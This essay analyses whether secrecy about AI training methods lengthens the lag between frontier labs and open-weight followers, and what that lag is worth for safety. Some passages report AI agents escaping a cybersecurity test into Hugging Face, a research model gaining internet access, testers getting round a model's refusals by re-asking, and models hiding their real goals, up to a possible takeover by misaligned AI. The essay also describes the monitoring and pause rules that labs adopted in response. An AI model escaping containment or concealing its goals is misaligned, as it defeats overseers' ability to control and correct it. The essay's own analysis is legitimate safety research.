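An agreement to withhold methods would make breaches by publication easy to detect, since everyone would see the paper, but leaks through staff would be much harder to prove. The greater difficulty is that the leaders would get most of the benefit. DeepSeek would give up reputation, recruits and customers to protect OpenAI's advantage, so the leaders would have to offer it something valuable in return, such as chips or their own methods. The American government is trying to keep both from Chinese companies. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing on what to keep from everyone else.

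An agreement to withhold methods would not bind outsiders either. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out themselves and published it.

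## Will AI that does AI research lengthen or shorten the lag?

AI agents now do much of the routine research work at the leading laboratories, and followers can buy or download agents that are only months behind the leaders' own. The agents probably help the leaders more, because leaders have better models and more chips to run them on. There is no clear sign yet that this has lengthened the lag in months, but each month of lag covers more progress than it used to.

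### Who gains more from research agents

A laboratory can use a new model for its own research before outsiders have access to it, as Anthropic's staff did for six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer's speed depends only on how good its own models are, a follower six months behind passes through each stage as fast as the leader did, so the lag stays at six months however fast both go.

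A shortage of chips would slow the follower at every stage. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A follower with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute for experiments would progress at 0.1^0.45 ≈ 35% of the leader's speed. If agents did all the research, the follower would also have a tenth of the labour, because agents run on chips, and its speed would fall to 10% of the leader's. DeepSeek can hire good researchers for about half of what OpenAI pays, and automation would make that advantage matter less. The exponents are only one modeller's choice, and the formula leaves out everything a follower gains by copying.

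Access to the leaders' products helps followers. A follower that rents a leader's newest public model does its research with a better model than the leader had at the same stage. It should get through that stage faster, if it has enough chips for the experiments. Agents can already reproduce most published results when they have the original code, and they can try many variations of an idea that a rival has only announced.

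Agents would also shorten the time each method stays secret, but this might not shrink the leader's advantage. Suppose a laboratory finds 12 useful methods a year and each stays secret for seven months. At any time it has about seven methods that nobody else has. If agents make everyone's research three times as fast, the laboratory finds 36 methods a year and each stays secret for a third as long, so it still has about seven.

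Experiments that need little compute are the easiest for a follower to automate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records. METR cautioned that what matters when training a model with 124 million weights on eight chips is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion weights.

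### What agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total workdays than people. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put that figure at $2,400, or about $600,000 per researcher over a working year. OpenAI pays only the computing cost, while a follower must either pay full price to rent a model or use a weaker one of its own.

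The follow-up also estimated how often agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October, as 虎嗅's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) also reported. In October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users.

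These are OpenAI's measurements of its own agents, on tasks its researchers chose to delegate. Researchers probably delegate harder work as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. But finishing more tasks doesn't speed up research by the same amount. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such figures, and said compute may become a tighter limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. In September it reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

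Choosing which experiments to run is closer to planning. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them all, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the result. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, and the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

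That result could help followers, since they lack compute for experiments most of all and can buy access to Opus 5.5. But the leaders can use the model too, and eight tasks are a small sample of research. Models did worse on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), another test of judgement, in which they chose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. TasteVal is more relevant here because it measures what the experiments achieved rather than agreement with people's opinions.

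METR also investigated how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli reports that METR put AI's share at 80%, but argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra research compute Anthropic would have bought to make use of its faster researchers.

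The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, but Anthropic did so later. If so, Anthropic, one of the best-equipped laboratories, took about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit of a known kind of training, even if, as Ho had heard, it reproduced the basic approach within two weeks. The delay would then have come from scaling up the method, and secrecy about the basic idea would explain little of it.

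### Why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster

OpenAI's loss figures are the best public evidence on whether the leading developers have started to improve faster at pretraining. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to what comes next in the text. OpenAI tested all its models on the same text, which came from its own software and which none of them was supposed to have seen in training.

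虎嗅 put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (自由時報, 2026) reported that an unreleased model has reached 0.732. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models and found a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, a sevenfold acceleration.

Unpublished methods could have caused the bend, but so could larger training runs, better data or a flaw in the measurement. gw attributes the bend to two years of stored-up research and points out that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, in those terms. OpenAI's earlier trouble with pretraining had also left it with spare compute. If gw is right, people did most of the research before agents were much use. Secrecy could still matter in that case, because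 some of the methods may have stayed inside OpenAI for up to two years.

虎嗅 reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contributed to some of the company's insights about pretraining, but nobody has published a figure that separates its contribution from those of people, chips and data.

Much of the gain in training efficiency may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs took 10¹⁹ operations, far below frontier scale, and the recipes tested did not include unpublished ones. If the split is similar at OpenAI, a rival that learned OpenAI's training method but didn't have its data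 would get the smaller part of the gain.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the bend in the curve came from the measurement, because OpenAI's test text is all code and newer models train on more code than older ones did. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used little test text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it probably doesn't explain a bend in 2026.

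The acceleration in loss doesn't mean the models' abilities grew seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indexes, including ECI, did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Capability can also rise with little change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

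Together, the loss figures are fairly good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but they are poor evidence of the cause. They don't show that OpenAI has a secret method that yields seven times its rivals' progress.

### Whether followers are speeding up too

Anyone can measure the loss of an open-weight model if its developer has also released the pretrained version. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) measures it for the pretrained versions of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 ECI points a year, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. About half of that, 6.9 points a year, would have come without any improvement in loss, mainly through better post-training.

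Ivanov cites a trend of 16.6 points a year for the whole frontier. At those two rates, the followers fall another 3.3 points behind each year, which adds about 2.4 months to the lag annually. With Epoch AI's other recent figure for the frontier, 14 points a year, the lag grows by less than a month annually, and the difference between the rates is well within the error. Ivanov fitted straight lines, which can't reveal a change in the rate of progress, and few of the 19 models could have benefited from anything the followers learned after February 2026. The study therefore can't show whether the followers have begun a similar acceleration.

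The usual measure of lag also changes only after a delay when the leader speeds up. If the leader doubles its speed and a follower six months behind does not, the backward gap stays at six months for the first six months, because the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up. The gap then grows by half a month every month, reaching nine months a year after the change and 15 months after two years.

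If the whole frontier had doubled its speed in October 2025 while followers kept their old pace, the backward gap would have been about ten months by December 2026. Most estimates of the lag are between four and eight months, and the lag on hacking has held roughly steady. Private tests gave eight to ten months for the first half of 2026, but this calculation predicts hardly any increase that early. Either the followers sped up as well, or the frontier as a whole accelerated less than Anthropic did. The second explanation is quite possible, since Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI for part of that time.

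### What a month of lag is worth

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software task a model completes half the time has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If it doubles every T months, a follower L months behind can manage tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of

2^(L/T).

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leader's is 2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2 times as long as that of a follower four months behind, and about 4.7 times as long as that of one eight months behind. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the leader is at 27 hours, a follower four months behind would manage about 12 and a half hours, and one eight months behind just under six.

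| Doubling time | Factor at four months behind | Factor at eight months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 2 months | 4.0 | 16 |

The lags are the same in every row, so the factor rises only when the doubling time shortens, although the difference in hours grows even when the doubling time is fixed. When task lengths doubled every eight months, a follower eight months behind could do tasks half as long as the leader's. To keep that ratio today, it would have to cut its lag to 3.6 months.

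A model that can do tasks 4.7 times as long is not 4.7 times as useful or dangerous. Both the leader's model and the follower's may be good enough for work that takes an hour, but the difference between them could be decisive for a research project that takes a person three days. Such projects speed up the development of the next model.

### Forecasts and what would settle them

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. A follower could then stay exactly six months behind and still have vastly weaker AI than the leader. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 implies slower progress. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple model in February 2026 to predict 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.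 On that timeline, human researchers would still limit the pace for several more years, and followers can hire them. Kwa's forecast predates most of the evidence above.

The effect on the lag depends heavily on how soon a shortage of compute slows the leaders' agents. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a twofold speed-up from extra research labour shows that compute is not yet a severe limit, though it could become one. Tadepalli's estimate weakens that inference, because compute may have grown along with the labour. If compute for experiments does become the limit, the leaders will gain less from each additional agent, but they will still have more chips for experiments than anyone else.

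None of these forecasts is about the lag itself. The most useful evidence would be how long open-weight models take to match frontier models trained after February 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated attacks in four months, which doesn't suggest a longer lag, but this is one case in one field. Several gaps of nine months or more in 2027, on private tests in different subjects, would suggest a longer lag. New limits on chips and distillation could also cause such gaps, so followers outside China, such as Mistral in France, would make a better comparison.

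OpenAI's next few models should show whether its acceleration was a one-off. If it came from two years of stored-up research and unused chips, loss should soon fall more slowly again. If agents are driving it, loss should keep falling at least as fast. Outsiders would also need to know how much compute and what data each model used to tell whether secret methods are responsible. A follower that matched OpenAI's loss on the same text with no more compute would have found methods or data at least as good, even if OpenAI never published its own.

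## Is the delay long enough to matter for safety?

Keeping training methods secret probably gives enough time to fix a specific fault in a model or its safeguards, but not enough for the two larger jobs that people hope to do with the delay. One is for the leading laboratory to slow down and work on making its models safe, which requires a lead over its closest rival. The other is for governments, software companies and everyone else to prepare for what new models can do, which requires time before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards.

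### Time for a leader to slow down

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes the best-known argument for keeping a lead. If developers publish their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the frontier. This matters most when a company is about to build AI that outperforms people, because it may be unable to finish the controls until the AI exists. Bostrom gives the example of a team that needs six more months to finish the controls once the rest of the AI is complete. A team with a year's lead can take that time, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful team. The more teams there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without the controls.

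A lead can also pay for safety measures that make a model slower or less capable. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If such a measure works like a loss of effective compute, it converts into months in the same way as a shortage of chips. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a measure that doubles the compute needed for a given result uses up

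ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months of lead.

A hundredfold penalty uses up 20 months of a developer's lead. Bostrom also warned that long leads make it easier for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who assessed the stages of Kimi K3's training, sorts possible responses to the danger into plans that differ in how much time they make available. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, used these plans in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* summarises them:

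- In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other, which gains about a decade.
- In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese projects to extend its lead.
- In Plan C, a leading company spends part of its own lead on safety.
- In Plan D, the companies race at full speed, so nobody spends any lead on safety.

Another option, Plan S, is an indefinite halt. Secrecy matters most to Plan C, because the time for safety work has to come from the company's own lead. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* condenses. They assume a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. The company keeps improving its models until they are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to do so. It waits until then to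 pause because stronger models get more safety research done each month. It saves some of the lead so that the models don't have to rush once they take over.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't think this is enough time. They write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", meaning that control is seized by AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend. They also expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than the plan recommends.

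Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the AI 2040 scenario, thinks the safety work will probably take more than a year. One reason he gives in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* is that a clever model could hide its real goals until it no longer needed to, so tests might not show developers that they had failed. Developers might also have to stop and repeat a training run several times on the way to superintelligence, and each safety measure takes time. If humans did all the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough.

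The roadmap is a supplement to AI 2040, so its pessimism is hardly independent of Kokotajlo's. All these figures are guesses, because nobody has made a superintelligent system safe. Someone who expects advanced AI to be easy to control would estimate that much less time is needed, and might think a lead is unnecessary.

### Time for everyone else to prepare

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. If a certain level of ability lets a novice attack a power grid, that ability will eventually spread unless governments impose intrusive controls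 on ordinary computers. Without such controls, they can only use the time before it spreads to adapt.

To defend against hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best available models and planning for recovery after a large attack. Toner's suggestions for biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Toner offers these as sketches rather than expert recommendations, and most of them would take a government years to carry out.

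The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it. If tests give six months' warning before a frontier model gains the ability, and open-weight models gain it six months after that, defenders have a year. Better forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer, just as slower spread can. Toner favours both, and values the existing delay before open-weight equivalents appear.

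*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a related argument that adaptation should complement restrictions on AI, and defines resilience as the capacity to adapt. A country could make good use of a short warning if it already had this capacity, but not if it first had to create an agency and train its staff.

AISI describes the four-to-seven-month lag it measured in hacking as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. That time ends permanently when a developer releases the weights of a comparable model, because nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro had few safeguards, and although it occasionally refused the testers' hacking tasks, they got around this by asking again. A full attempt at one of the simulated attacks cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models they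 were matched against.

Defenders have not been able to use much of this window. One example is Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers. About 4% had therefore been fixed seven months after the project began and three months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

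Some of the reports may have been recent, and some repairs may be missing from the ledger. But if the 217 repairs were spread over seven months, maintainers fixed about 31 flaws a month, so an extra month of secrecy would let them fix about 31 more out of nearly 4,900. They were short of people to check and repair software, and more warning alone would not have solved that.

### How many of those months come from secrecy

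The table compares these needs with the delays that secrecy might cause.

| Need or delay | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Time needed** | | |
| Work on controlling a finished AI, in Bostrom's example | 6 months | Hypothetical |
| Lead assumed in Plan C, which may well be too short | 1 to 12 months | Judged |
| Making superintelligent AI safe, according to Kokotajlo | More than a year | Judged |
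| Repairing the flaws in Anthropic's ledger | About 4% marked fixed after 7 months | Measured |
| **Time available** | | |
| Lag of open-weight models in hacking, from all causes | 4 to 7 months | Measured |
| Part of a follower's lag due to secrecy about ordinary methods | About 1 month | Calculated from judged rates |
| Delay to DeepSeek's finished R1 because OpenAI hid o1's method | A few weeks | Judged from release dates |
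| Delay to DeepMind if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 completely secret | 6 months (1 to 18) | Judged |
| Delay to an equally equipped rival from hiding one tenfold breakthrough for six months | Up to 6 months | Calculated |

Only the total lag has been measured. Estimates of the part that comes from secrecy range from a few weeks to six months, and the longest apply only when there is complete silence or a rare breakthrough.

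Secrecy does least to help society prepare. Publishing every ordinary method might bring open-weight models about a month closer to the frontier, but Toner's measures would take years. Secrecy could do more to help a leading developer pause, because the rival that matters then is the nearest one, which usually has plenty of chips and would gain most from learning the method early.

### Would leaked methods waste a decisive lead?

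Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that secrecy is worth far more than this. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that American laboratories would be years ahead if they could protect their methods, an advantage equal to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He wrote that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. He expected the key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless the laboratories improved their security.

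The figures fit together, since such an advantage is worth 10 to 20 months at the growth rate used above. But an advantage that large takes a long time to build. Aschenbrenner put the basic improvement in methods at about threefold a year, with further gains on top. At threefold a year, a laboratory would have to keep more than two years' worth of methods from its rivals to be ten times as efficient as they are, and more than four years' worth to be 100 times as efficient. If rivals instead found each method after seven months, its advantage would level off at

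3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9,

which is worth less than three months. A higher rate of improvement would help Aschenbrenner's case. At the tenfold rate that Ho guessed, one year of well-kept secrets would be enough for a tenfold advantage.

Some secrets have surely leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared, and he could argue that this is why open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. But DeepSeek seems to have worked out much of the method for reasoning models from OpenAI's announcement, which better security at OpenAI would not have prevented.

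His argument that companies can keep secrets when they try is stronger. Employees of some trading firms told him they could ruin their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet those firms stay ahead. He thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Some object that strict security slows research. He replies that a 10% slowdown may hurt one company competing with others, but the country is better off with 90% of its progress protected than with all of it stolen. This comparison assumes that everything leaks at once without strict security, but rivals may need several months to get each method.

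### A few months at the critical moment

Even a short delay might be valuable if it came at the right time. AI agents may soon do most safety research, and a lab could then do years of work in a few months. This is part of the reasoning behind Plan C.

But agents would also shorten how long each method stays secret. If they made everyone's research three times as fast, a six-month delay would shrink to two months, and the leader's safety researchers would get no more done in those two months than they do in six months today. They would get more done during the delay only if the leader had more or faster agents than the rival.

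Work that depends on people, such as reviewing a model's research, repairing a hospital's software or passing a law, would take about as long as before, but people would have two months to do it instead of six. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the main limit on safety work once models are very capable, because people would have to check that the models' research was correct.

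A leader that slows down may also lose less of its lead than it seems. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a case in which Chinese progress depends mostly on leaked American models and methods. An American slowdown would then slow China too, so they call it "basically free". Kokotajlo likewise thinks that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If they are right, good secrecy would in one respect make the leader lose more ground during a pause, because a follower that can't copy the leader has more reason to do its own research and would continue it during the pause. An American rival with its own research programme would keep going in any case.

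Pausing also uses up a laboratory's lead. A laboratory that is six months ahead and pauses for four months has two months left for the next problem, unless it finds new methods faster than its rivals.

### What leaders have done with their time

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

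Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules that came with the pause. Monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must stop the training run or test.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

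OpenAI's two pauses totaled less than four weeks, and it took them during a close race. In October its best model was still tied with one of Anthropic's for first place on Epoch AI's index, although any setback may show up only in later models. A laboratory evidently doesn't need a long lead to stop for two weeks. Both pauses were for work on containment and monitoring, where engineers can tell when they have finished a particular repair. No leading laboratory has yet stopped for the months that Bostrom's example would require.

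In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did, which left it freer to continue. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, in The Next Web, reports that critics cited this change in their November statement. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but outsiders can no longer rely on a promise that it will.

Anthropic also set the clearest example of a company using its lead to help others prepare when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. But it gave them time to prepare mainly by withholding the model. If it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone while keeping the training method secret, attackers would have had the model on the same day as defenders.

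Competition tends to use up a laboratory's lead before the laboratory can use it for safety work. OpenAI waited about seven months after pretraining GPT-4 to release it, and Buck doubts that the company could wait that long with a leading model now. A laboratory that gained an extra month from secrecy might release its next model with a larger advantage over its rivals instead of using the month for safety work.

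### What secrecy costs safety research

Withholding methods also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. METR found this when it prepared its Frontier Risk Report on the danger of AI companies losing control of their models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by the METR staff member who ran the project, explains that METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to that danger. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four participating companies answered that theirs did not. But it could not ask them to describe their training in detail, which might have revealed problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

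The companies could also remove information before publication. For months only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything, and one employee who tested a company's systems from inside couldn't even tell his manager how the work was going. When METR could talk to more people, those people raised a range of considerations that the small group had missed.

Buck considers safety training the most important subject on which insiders know much more than outsiders. One example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Very little is public about how the leading companies do it, or how they combine safety training with the reinforcement learning that gives a model its skills. That combination could affect whether a model learns to deceive its developers. Some insiders have moderately changed their views on the danger after learning how their company trains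 its models, while others say it made little difference.

### Publishing safety work separately

A laboratory could reduce these costs by publishing what matters for safety and withholding the rest. Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques even while warning about openness in general. Toner made a detailed case for this in her Senate testimony, listing five kinds of information that companies could share:

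- results of tests for dangerous abilities
- the goals and rules they train their models to follow
- their reasons for thinking that their precautions are sufficient
- data on how far AI has automated their own research
- reports from whistleblowers.

Toner pointed out that this list overlaps very little with the companies' trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish versions of the rules they train their models to follow, so companies can disclose at least that item without revealing trade secrets. They could also disclose many simple facts about training. For example, a company can disclose that it accidentally trained a model on the model's written reasoning, which may teach the model to hide its intentions, without revealing the rest of its training method.

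But the list does not include the safety training that Buck most wants to know about. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, is useful for safety and also makes the model easier to sell. A company that published such a technique would help its competitors, but if it left out how the technique fits with the rest of the training, safety researchers might not learn enough.

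Bostrom expected safety research to be fairly open anyway, so he thought general openness would mostly speed up other AI research and leave less time for safety. Buck's account suggests that safety research has been only partly as open as Bostrom expected. If companies keep their safety techniques secret along with everything else, a rival may catch up in ability without learning how to make its model safe. In one of the good outcomes in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, the leader solves alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and shares the solution with its competitors. The solution must also take few enough resources for competitors to use.

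If information is too sensitive to publish, Toner suggests that companies disclose it to the government or to an independent auditor who works on site under a confidentiality agreement. METR's experience shows that auditors can learn useful things this way, but also that restrictions on whom they may talk to make their analysis slower and probably worse. The METR employee still thinks auditing can accomplish a lot, especially if companies let auditors work inside them.

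Plan A would go much further and have companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Companies could give up secrecy because an international agreement, rather than one company's lead, would provide the time for safety work. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. The METR employee, who would welcome such openness, concedes that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. Readers of *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that nobody could make the methods secret again if the agreement collapsed, and that people might use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Withholding the techniques after publication would not prevent this, because those models are already on private computers.
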